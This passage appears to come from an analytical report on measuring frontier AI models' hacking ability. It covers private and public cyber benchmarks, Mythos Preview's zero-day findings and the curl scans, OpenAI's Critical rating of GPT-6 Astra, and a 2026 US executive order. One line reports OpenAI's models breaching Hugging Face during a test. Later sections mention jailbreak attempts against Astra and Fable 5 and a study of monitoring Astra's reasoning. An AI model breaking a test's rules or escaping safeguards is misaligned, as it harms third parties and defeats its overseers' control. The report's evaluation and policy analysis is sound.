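No model had solved any of the scenarios when Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* presented the suite, less than a year before Astra's launch. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex then failed every scenario too. Epoch AI collected the scores that Anthropic, Meta and Google had published by June, and it confirmed with Irregular that different developers' scores were comparable. The later scores for OpenAI's models come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

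| Model | Runs completed in full |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28%, later 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

The test cannot rank the models that scored zero, though their skill may differ considerably, just as a saturated test cannot rank the models at the top. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 also scored zero, although it often completed the early stages of a scenario. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts its overall ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and attributes most of the remaining gap to difficulty in sustaining a long chain of steps. AISI could not tell from its ranges whether open-weight models stalled for this reason or because they lacked a particular skill. Irregular's finding supports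 the first explanation, at least for GLM-5.2.

CyScenarioBench had only 11 scenarios when Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 when it tested Astra, so each scenario is worth nine or ten points. If Anthropic used a suite of about that size, Mythos 5's 7.5-point lead over Mythos Preview could come from one scenario. Astra's 32-point lead over Sol is much harder to explain that way.

Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, Astra completed about two thirds of its runs on those nine. A model that solved the same nine every time would score 90%. CyScenarioBench can therefore still measure gains in reliability, but only one scenario is left that could show a new model doing something Astra cannot.

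### FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber is almost certainly the benchmark that Axios dated to late June. Irregular's announcement is undated, but it includes the three goals that Axios listed: running code on another machine, gaining more rights on a system than the attacker started with, and reaching a restricted network. Irregular also called FrontierCyber its newest benchmark when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

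Each challenge combines a real system, such as a phone, a database or a browser, with a fixed goal and starting conditions. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the model where to look. The model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string that it can reach only by achieving the goal. Some challenges use old software with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test the model's ability to build exploits rather than find flaws.

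Nobody knows in advance how to solve a challenge on up-to-date software, so Irregular has to predict its difficulty. It considers, for example, how closely security researchers have already examined the code and how strong the system's defences are. It sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and checks its predictions against models' results. It also records partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal.

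| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The predictions do not fit these results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular accepts that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends judging a model by the whole suite. The rise from 34 to 86 solved challenges is therefore better evidence of progress than the change in any one difficulty band.

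The zeros at Elite level are also less informative than they look. If the percentages are simple shares of each band, Sol's 34 solutions imply that the three lower bands contain at least about 195 of the 226 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 30 challenges would fail them all about one time in five. Some challenges may also be impossible because the software has no flaw that leads to the goal, so FrontierCyber's maximum achievable score is unknown, as is ExploitGym's.

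FrontierCyber changes with the software it uses. If a model finds a new flaw and the maintainers publish a fix, the same challenge no longer tests discovery. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. Even identical challenges might become easier between a June run and a September run.

Such shifts can be large. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in its first assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) in the comparison with Astra. If Irregular only added challenges and Sol solved the same 19 as before, then it also solved 15 of the 29 new ones. But some of the older challenges may have become easier, or Sol may have been luckier the second time.

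Even tests that use current software do not completely exclude published information. In one challenge, Sol exploited a flaw that the maintainers had fixed in their public code 55 minutes before the test began. The release containing the fix came out four days later.

Astra found several zero-days during the tests, including flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, but Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. A complete attack on a normally configured browser would have required another exploit.

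OpenAI reported a stronger result on 1 September. In assessments led by its experts, Astra turned previously unknown flaws into working exploits against a hardened operating system and a hardened browser, including its sandbox. Both companies' findings can be true, since OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or better tools, and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Together, the results suggest that Astra can sometimes succeed against such targets, but not reliably.

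Irregular's third suite has 22 short tasks and leaves little room for higher scores. Astra averaged 100% in two of its three areas. In the third, avoiding detection, it averaged 52%, about the same as Sol's 51% and no better than GPT-5.5's earlier 54%. AISI's ranges do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so this weakness would not lower its scores there.

### Private tasks and close partners

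Models are less likely to have memorised solutions to private tasks. This matters particularly for CyScenarioBench, because its simulated organisations stay the same from one model to the next. However, the tasks may not be hidden from the companies whose models they measure. OpenAI and Anthropic use Irregular's tests to assess their own models, and Anthropic added CyScenarioBench to the results it reports for Claude Opus 5.

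Secrecy also prevents anyone outside Irregular and its partners from checking its scenarios for faults. Epoch AI could spot the vague descriptions in CyberGym only because the tasks were public. On Irregular's short tasks, Sol averaged 91% for finding and exploiting flaws in the first assessment and 85% in the second. Outsiders cannot tell whether the drop came from changes to the tasks, changes to the scoring or just chance.

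Outsiders can partly check FrontierCyber's results because Irregular reports the new flaws to the companies or projects responsible for the software. If those developers confirm a flaw and publish a fix, outsiders will know that the model found a real one. They still won't know how many attempts failed or whether Irregular judged the difficulty correctly.

Irregular describes itself as a "trusted partner" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it praises OpenAI's commitment to testing in its assessments of both Sol and Astra. It needs these companies' permission to test models before release. It also builds new tests, so it benefits if customers believe the old ones are exhausted. None of this shows that its results are biased, and it isn't obvious which way a bias would go. A high score can advertise a model's skill, but it can also lead to costly safeguards and a delayed release. Irregular's assessment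 of Sol was not very promotional, since it rated the model only slightly above GPT-5.5 and called it unreliable at many complete operations.

### Time, access and money

Irregular had worked on FrontierCyber for about six months when it announced the benchmark, and AISI took almost as long to build Zero Energy. Some evaluators told Axios for its 24 July article that they often have only days to test a new model before its release.

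Such short tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes a preliminary assessment by METR, which ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR wanted more time, more tasks and more information from Anthropic. It was assessing whether the model could automate AI research, but testers of hacking ability have the same difficulty. AISI tested the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the version of the model for general release, and likewise described its findings as interim results from a "compressed testing window".

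Shared connections and usage caps further reduce the time available for testing. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took nearly two days, so a tester with three days could not fit in two such runs one after the other. Running several at once would use up the shared allowance faster.

Harder tests also need more computing power. Comparing ten models on ExploitBench, or repeating the test with a larger token budget, could cost several times the $25,000 spent on Mythos Preview's run.

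New flaws can cost even more. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

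At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and a test the size of Cybench would cost $2 million to $4 million. The evaluator would also have to decide how long to keep the flaws secret. Reporting them would protect the software's users but soon spoil the test, because the fixes would become public.

OpenAI avoided this expense by rebuilding ExploitBench with recently published flaws, but that edition mainly measures how well models build exploits. FrontierCyber also measures how well they find flaws, and Irregular does not have to buy any for it. However, Irregular must maintain racks of phones and other equipment, and it cannot be sure that every challenge has a solution.

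Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks short test periods, restricted access and high costs stem partly from evaluators' dependence on AI companies. He told Axios that the companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during a model's training instead of just before release. This would give them more time, but they would depend on the developer to grant access even earlier.

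Evaluators must also watch for models that break a test's rules, because breaking them can invalidate a score. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026 during such a test.

### Wiz, Vals AI and BB Arena

Public leaderboards cover more models than Irregular's reports and are updated more often. In November 2026, the top scores on Wiz's leaderboard and Vals AI's *CyberBench* were near 80%, while the best model on BB Arena, a leaderboard for attacks on web applications, solved only 22 of 100 tasks, according to BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*

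| Test | Tasks | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | 327 challenges in code, web, API and cloud security | 77.2% |
| Vals AI | 60 crashes to reproduce and 56 flaws to repair | 80.4% |
| BB Arena | 100 private web and API challenges | 22% |

Wiz's test has changed since its launch, when it had a separate category for finding zero-days, set no time limit for individual challenges and counted the best of three attempts. Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* reported that discovering zero-days and attacking cloud systems were still out of reach for AI agents. The current leaderboard has no zero-day category, limits each run to 1,000 seconds and ranks agents by their success on a single attempt. Its leading agent scores 82.6% on cloud security.

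The overall score is the average of four category scores, regardless of how many challenges each category has. Web security has 29 challenges, taken from a public puzzle website, and cloud security has 23, taken from Wiz's own competitions. Together they make up 16% of the challenges but half of the score. Each cloud challenge counts nearly ten times as much as each of the 221 code challenges. The leading agent scores lowest on code, at 65.8%, so weighting every challenge equally would lower its overall score to about 71%.

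Wiz is unusually useful for separating a model's skill from the effect of the software used to run it. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 42% with a simple agent program and 59.3% with Anthropic's Claude Code. At launch, changing the software could move a model's score by more than 40 points. A government that tested a model with weak software could therefore place it well below a threshold that the same model would pass when an attacker ran it with better software.

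Vals AI uses flaws that date from after CyberGym's collection period and, in the crash tasks, does not describe the flaw to the model. The test has only 116 tasks, so the standard error at a score near 80% is almost four percentage points. The top systems score so close together that the test can hardly rank them.

Vals AI also counts a refusal as a failure. This probably explains why GPT-6 Astra scores 41%, far below the smaller GPT-6 Luna at 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55% with ordinary access and 75% through what appears to be Anthropic's programme for verified security users. These scores help customers judge what a model will do on request, but they can be badly misleading as estimates of its underlying hacking ability.

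BB Arena's challenges are harder to complete because the model gets no source code or hints and must prove four successive stages of an attack. Claude Opus 5 solved 22 challenges, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each, a difference well within the standard error of about four. The full run cost $33 for DeepSeek's model and $923 for Opus 5.

The low scores may partly reflect limited time. Fourteen of the 20 ranked models averaged 23 to 26 minutes per challenge, which suggests that a time limit often stopped them. BB Arena also has a commercial reason to show that current models do badly, because it offers similar challenges as AI training material.

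The ranking also leaves out some of the strongest hacking models. BB Arena excludes any configuration that refuses more than 10 of the 100 challenges on safety grounds. This rule removed 11 of the 31 configurations tested. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Mythos 5 has a ranked score, so the top result of 22% is not an estimate of what the best models could do without safeguards.

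## Evidence from real software: Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

As models neared the maximum scores on benchmarks, developers and analysts began to look at what models could do to software that people use. Anthropic pointed to newly discovered flaws when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI relied on attacks against a real browser and operating system when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest hacking rating in September. Such evidence can show that a model finds flaws nobody had reported, but it is a poor basis for comparing models because the software, the money spent and the amount of human help differ from case to case.

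### Anthropic's claims at launch

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April after testing it internally for about a month, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that human reviewers had missed in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

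Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same set of Firefox flaws. According to a short online summary of the launch, *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 2, out of several hundred attempts. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large. The summary also reports that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview discovered were still unpatched. Anthropic could not safely publish their details, so outsiders had to take most of the claims about new flaws on trust.

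Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally. The project gave selected technology companies and open-source projects early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, more than about its ability to find flaws.

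### Vulnerability counts at 21 organisations

In June, Epoch AI separately assessed the model's ability to build exploits and to find flaws in source code. It could rely on its combined benchmark index for exploits, but it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws. Instead, it counted the vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations that had used the model through Project Glasswing. The number rated high or critical in severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI expected further growth because organisations often publish flaws some time after finding them.

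However, these organisations also had a reason to search much harder than before. The number of flaws found depends on how much people search and how many flaws each hour or dollar of searching turns up. If the 21 organisations did twice as much searching in May as in a normal month of 2025, each hour or dollar turned up about 1.8 times as many flaws. If they did 3.6 times as much, the whole rise could have happened without any improvement in the tools.

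The credits were large enough to matter, since $100 million would pay for about 490,000 Mythos Preview attempts on ExploitBench at the average cost of $204 each. OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar programme for defenders, added to the total. Epoch AI's count also covers only companies that had the model, so it doesn't measure how much the numbers rose elsewhere.

However, searching the same code with the same tools usually brings diminishing returns, because the easy flaws are found first. For extra searching to explain the whole rise, the organisations would probably have had to search more than 3.6 times as much. This argument is weaker for code that nobody had yet examined with AI, where even an older model might have found many flaws.

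A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. Anthropic's private benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz projects comes close to this. Models must find flaws themselves and then try to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. The Mythos models did clearly better than Opus 4.8, but the gap is much smaller than in the Firefox comparison.

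The companies' own accounts are favourable. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped strengthen some of AWS's best-tested software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. It was also using OpenAI's models, so that figure does not measure Mythos Preview alone. Epoch AI notes that these companies received free credits from Anthropic and are not neutral.

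### One flaw in curl

curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, runs on billions of devices, and its developers had already scanned the code with several AI products. It was therefore a much harder place to find something new. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what happened. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had accepted an offer of access through Project Glasswing, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent the team a report.

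The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false positives.) The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not list as vulnerabilities, and nearly all appeared to be real.

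Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and had probably found a dozen or more of its published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than those tools and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that later tools have fewer easy bugs left to find, and that the model might do better on other code.

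Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview could otherwise have found. Later discoveries make that less convincing. In June, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, including one that was 25 years old, and the security company AISLE had found six of the 18, according to Paganini (2026) in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced another 22 fixes for October, including one for the project's first high-severity flaw since 2023.

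Many of these flaws were probably already in the code during the May scan, so the scan seems to have found little because it missed flaws, not because none were left. This still counts against a great leap in the ability to find flaws, since a far better searcher should have found more of them. But it was a single scan of unknown cost, and a longer one might have found more.

Anthropic later started a scanning service for open-source projects, and in November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. This 11% confirmation rate is hard to compare with the one in five from May, because Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses, and curl had meanwhile raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. More of the 45 might have been confirmed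 under the old standard.

Counts of confirmed flaws also depend on whether people have time to confirm them. By November the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and its main developers were overloaded, mostly by accurate reports. They had accepted no vulnerability reports during July. Someone looking only at curl's monthly numbers might have mistaken that pause for a drop in the models' abilities.

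### AISLE and the small models

AISLE also challenged Anthropic directly. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when AISLE tested them on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, argues that the system built around a model, including its security expertise, matters more than the model. If he is right, restricting one model would do little to stop attackers from finding flaws.

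The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE made the task much easier for the small models by giving them the relevant part of the code, a description of the flaw to look for, and hints. Mythos Preview had to find the relevant code by itself.

The difference matters because nearly all code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (separate blocks of code), five of which contain a serious flaw. Suppose also that a model recognises 80% of flawed functions but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It would find four real flaws and raise about 500 false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound functions, the number of false alarms would fall to about ten. A model can therefore do well on selected pieces of code and still be nearly useless for searching a whole program, unless something else filters its results.

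Fort replied in a discussion of the essay that the critic had confused an experiment on small models with AISLE's real work. He said AISLE had matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos Preview at finding zero-days in heavily protected software such as curl. The six curl flaws in June support this, but they do not show that small open models are enough, because AISLE's system also uses proprietary models. Fort told Axios for *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that the system combines these with open models that AISLE has trained on its own expertise. AISLE also sells the system and advertises curl as a user.

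Fort's best argument is that a defender can afford to run a cheap model over far more code, and many adequate searches may find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant search in a few places. This works only if checking the results is also cheap. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers AISLE's study and a similar one, and notes that neither settles whether Mythos Preview has an advantage in building exploits.

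Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a large advance in building exploits, but is much less sure how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. Being able to build an exploit helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Why the models still needed experts

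Companies that had used the models did not all agree about these advantages. In May, several described their experience to Axios or in their own publications. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* concludes that the models worked best with experienced researchers, who could direct the search and tell exploitable flaws from noise.

Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false positives, although the rate fell as the company taught the models about the software they were searching. XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, called Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits". It said the model was less good at validating exploits and sometimes overstated the practical importance of a finding. Cisco says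 in its guidance that frontier models are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that the model is better at judging severity. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a false positive. Most of the problems Mythos Preview reported in curl were real bugs, but most of those it called vulnerabilities were not vulnerabilities. A company that counts only imaginary bugs as false positives will report a much lower rate than one that also counts harmless bugs. The 30% figure from Palo Alto Networks also combines results from several models.

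Expert help also makes a model's skill harder to measure. When a good researcher points a model at a promising part of a program, the result reflects the researcher's skill as well as the model's, and a company with weaker staff would get less from the same model. But testing without experts would understate the danger from skilled attackers. Lee Klarich, chief product officer at Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that attackers would not have the same learning curve, because exploiting software is already their expertise.

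### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had to decide in the summer whether a new model was dangerous enough to require stronger protections. It uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which describes levels of ability in words instead of setting a benchmark score. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but none had reached Critical.

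A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and, with no human help, turn them into working exploits of every severity. (A hardened system has extra protections against attack.) The other is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, but did not claim that it had. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

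By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it tested the new protections. On 3 September it released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical.

### The evidence behind the decision

OpenAI based its assessment on both benchmarks and expert-led work. It retired its old tests for the High level, internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, but that benchmark uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones.

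A new internal test, Sandbox Bench, came closer to the definition. Models have to break through 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one of the vulnerabilities involved are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. OpenAI surrounds this software with further layers of defence, so breaking through it is less than a complete attack on a hardened system.

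OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They gave it the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. This rule removes most of their contribution from the result, which matters given what users of Mythos Preview had reported.

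After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser that also escaped its sandbox. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system, and within 12 hours had used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

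These results match the wording of the threshold better than any benchmark score does, because the flaws were new, the targets were hardened, and nobody guided the model. But the results cover only two targets, not the "many" in the threshold, so OpenAI still had to judge how far they would generalise. The other tests presumably helped, since Astra had also found zero-days during the rebuilt version of ExploitBench and in Irregular's assessment.

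The expert-led work has gaps as a measurement. OpenAI did not name the products or describe their configurations, because the flaws might still be open to attack. It also gave no success rate and no result for Sol on the same targets. One success on each target proves that Astra can succeed, but not how often it would. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws, nobody can repeat the work on equal terms with a later model.

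### Outside checks and restrictions

The system card describes one outside assessment of Astra's hacking ability, in which Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is limited evidence against the Critical rating, because Irregular's hardest group contains only seven challenges, too few for a run of failures to mean much. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing. The system card includes work by AISI, but on whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning, not on how well it hacks. AISI's results on Zero Energy, which supported the Critical rating, came out three months after the release.

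Four private companies also tried to get past Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. So OpenAI wrote the threshold, did most of the testing and made the final decision. A Critical rating could bring the company publicity, but it also brought delays and restrictions that a company looking only for attention might have avoided.

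The restrictions greatly affect what customers can do. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of the test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, it completed 92%. In a broader test of advanced hacking work, Daybreak Blue gave full help with only 3.5% of requests. OpenAI first offered the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend Daybreak Blue afterwards.

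A threshold described in words cannot become saturated, and it can lead directly to a decision about security or access, but two companies may apply the same words differently. Anthropic's April claim about zero-days in every major operating system and browser sounds much like the first condition in OpenAI's definition. Yet the two companies have not published attacks by Mythos Preview and Astra on the same targets, with the same time limits and rules on human help. The published evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether Mythos Preview would have counted as Critical five months before Astra did.

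## The US order of 2 June 2026 and its 1 August deadline

OpenAI wrote the definition of a Critical model and also decided that GPT-6 Astra met it. Three months earlier, on 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told US agencies to set a government threshold for hacking ability and develop a classified way to test for it by 1 August. While the agencies worked on this, the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI case by case.

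### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers new models. It gave the agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

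Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when those partners receive the model. Some news reports, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, described the period as ending at the public release, which could come weeks later.

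| Role under section 3 | Officials |
|---|---|
| Carry out both tasks | The Treasury; the War Department, acting through the NSA director; the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| Give advice on both tasks | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; the Commerce Department, acting through the head of its standards institute, NIST |
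| Makes the designation | NSA director |
| Give advice on the designation | National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; CISA director; other War Department officials |

The order gives the three departments equal standing in the group, although the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as leading it. The NSA's director does have the final word on designating individual models, and may also have it on the threshold, because the order assigns "such a determination" to the director just after mentioning the threshold.

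NIST has a much smaller role, although it houses CAISI, the office that had already tested frontier models for the government. The three departments must consult NIST on the process and the framework, but the order does not list it among those who advise on a designation.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part.

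Section 3 of the order requires a classified process and does not direct any agency to publish a standard. It also does not specify whether the voluntary framework should be public. The agencies could therefore meet the deadline without telling the public what they test or which score counts. News reports nevertheless often described the order as a call for testing standards. Méndez, Rozen and Dey of Reuters, for example, wrote that it directed agencies to draft standards for advanced models.

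The label marks a model as potentially useful to defenders as well as dangerous. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, had warned the president that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

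The unsigned draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model, compared with 30 in the signed order. Section 3 otherwise hardly changed. The draft already had the classified process, the NSA director's role and the clause against mandatory licensing, in almost the same words. Providing access was voluntary in the draft too, although WIRED writes that it would have "required" companies to do so.

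Senior aides, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, revived the order within two weeks. Trump approved it on 1 June because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window, according to WIRED's sources.

A shorter window reduces the number of models the government has to test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a three-month period with six model releases. If all six were covered and each developer gave the government the full window, the government would be reviewing about two models at any time with a 30-day window and about six with a 90-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review six at once.

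It also burdens developers less. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. Thirty days would still be far more than some outside evaluators get.

### Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6

Most large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release, so *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubted that the order would change much in practice. But ten days after the signing, the government used a compulsory power against Anthropic.

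On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. It could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department also counted remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers' use of software over the internet was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

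The clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves departments' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under another law while the review in section 3 remained voluntary. Sacks had feared that the voluntary framework would become compulsory, but the department imposed the first compulsory licence separately, before the framework existed.

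Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

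This is one company's account of evidence that the government did not publish. If the account is accurate, the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do. Outsiders could not check whether officials had seen something worse.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

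Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to selected partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each of the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such tight limits.

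OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that the arrangement "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company accepted the limits for the short term because it thought this was the best route to a wider release, while it worked with the government on a repeatable process.

GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before the 13-day preview. The sequence was much like the one in the order, with government review first and access for selected partners next, although the agencies had not finished the framework. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July.

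It briefly seemed that a formal process might arrive early. On 1 July the Financial Times reported that the government and AI companies were in advanced talks on voluntary standards, and that an announcement could come the following week. According to Reuters' summary, the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) cautioned that the report relied on unnamed sources and that the scope and timing were provisional.

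No such announcement followed that week. On 29 July, three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. The White House later said it had completed the framework on time, but did not publish it.

### Where to put the threshold

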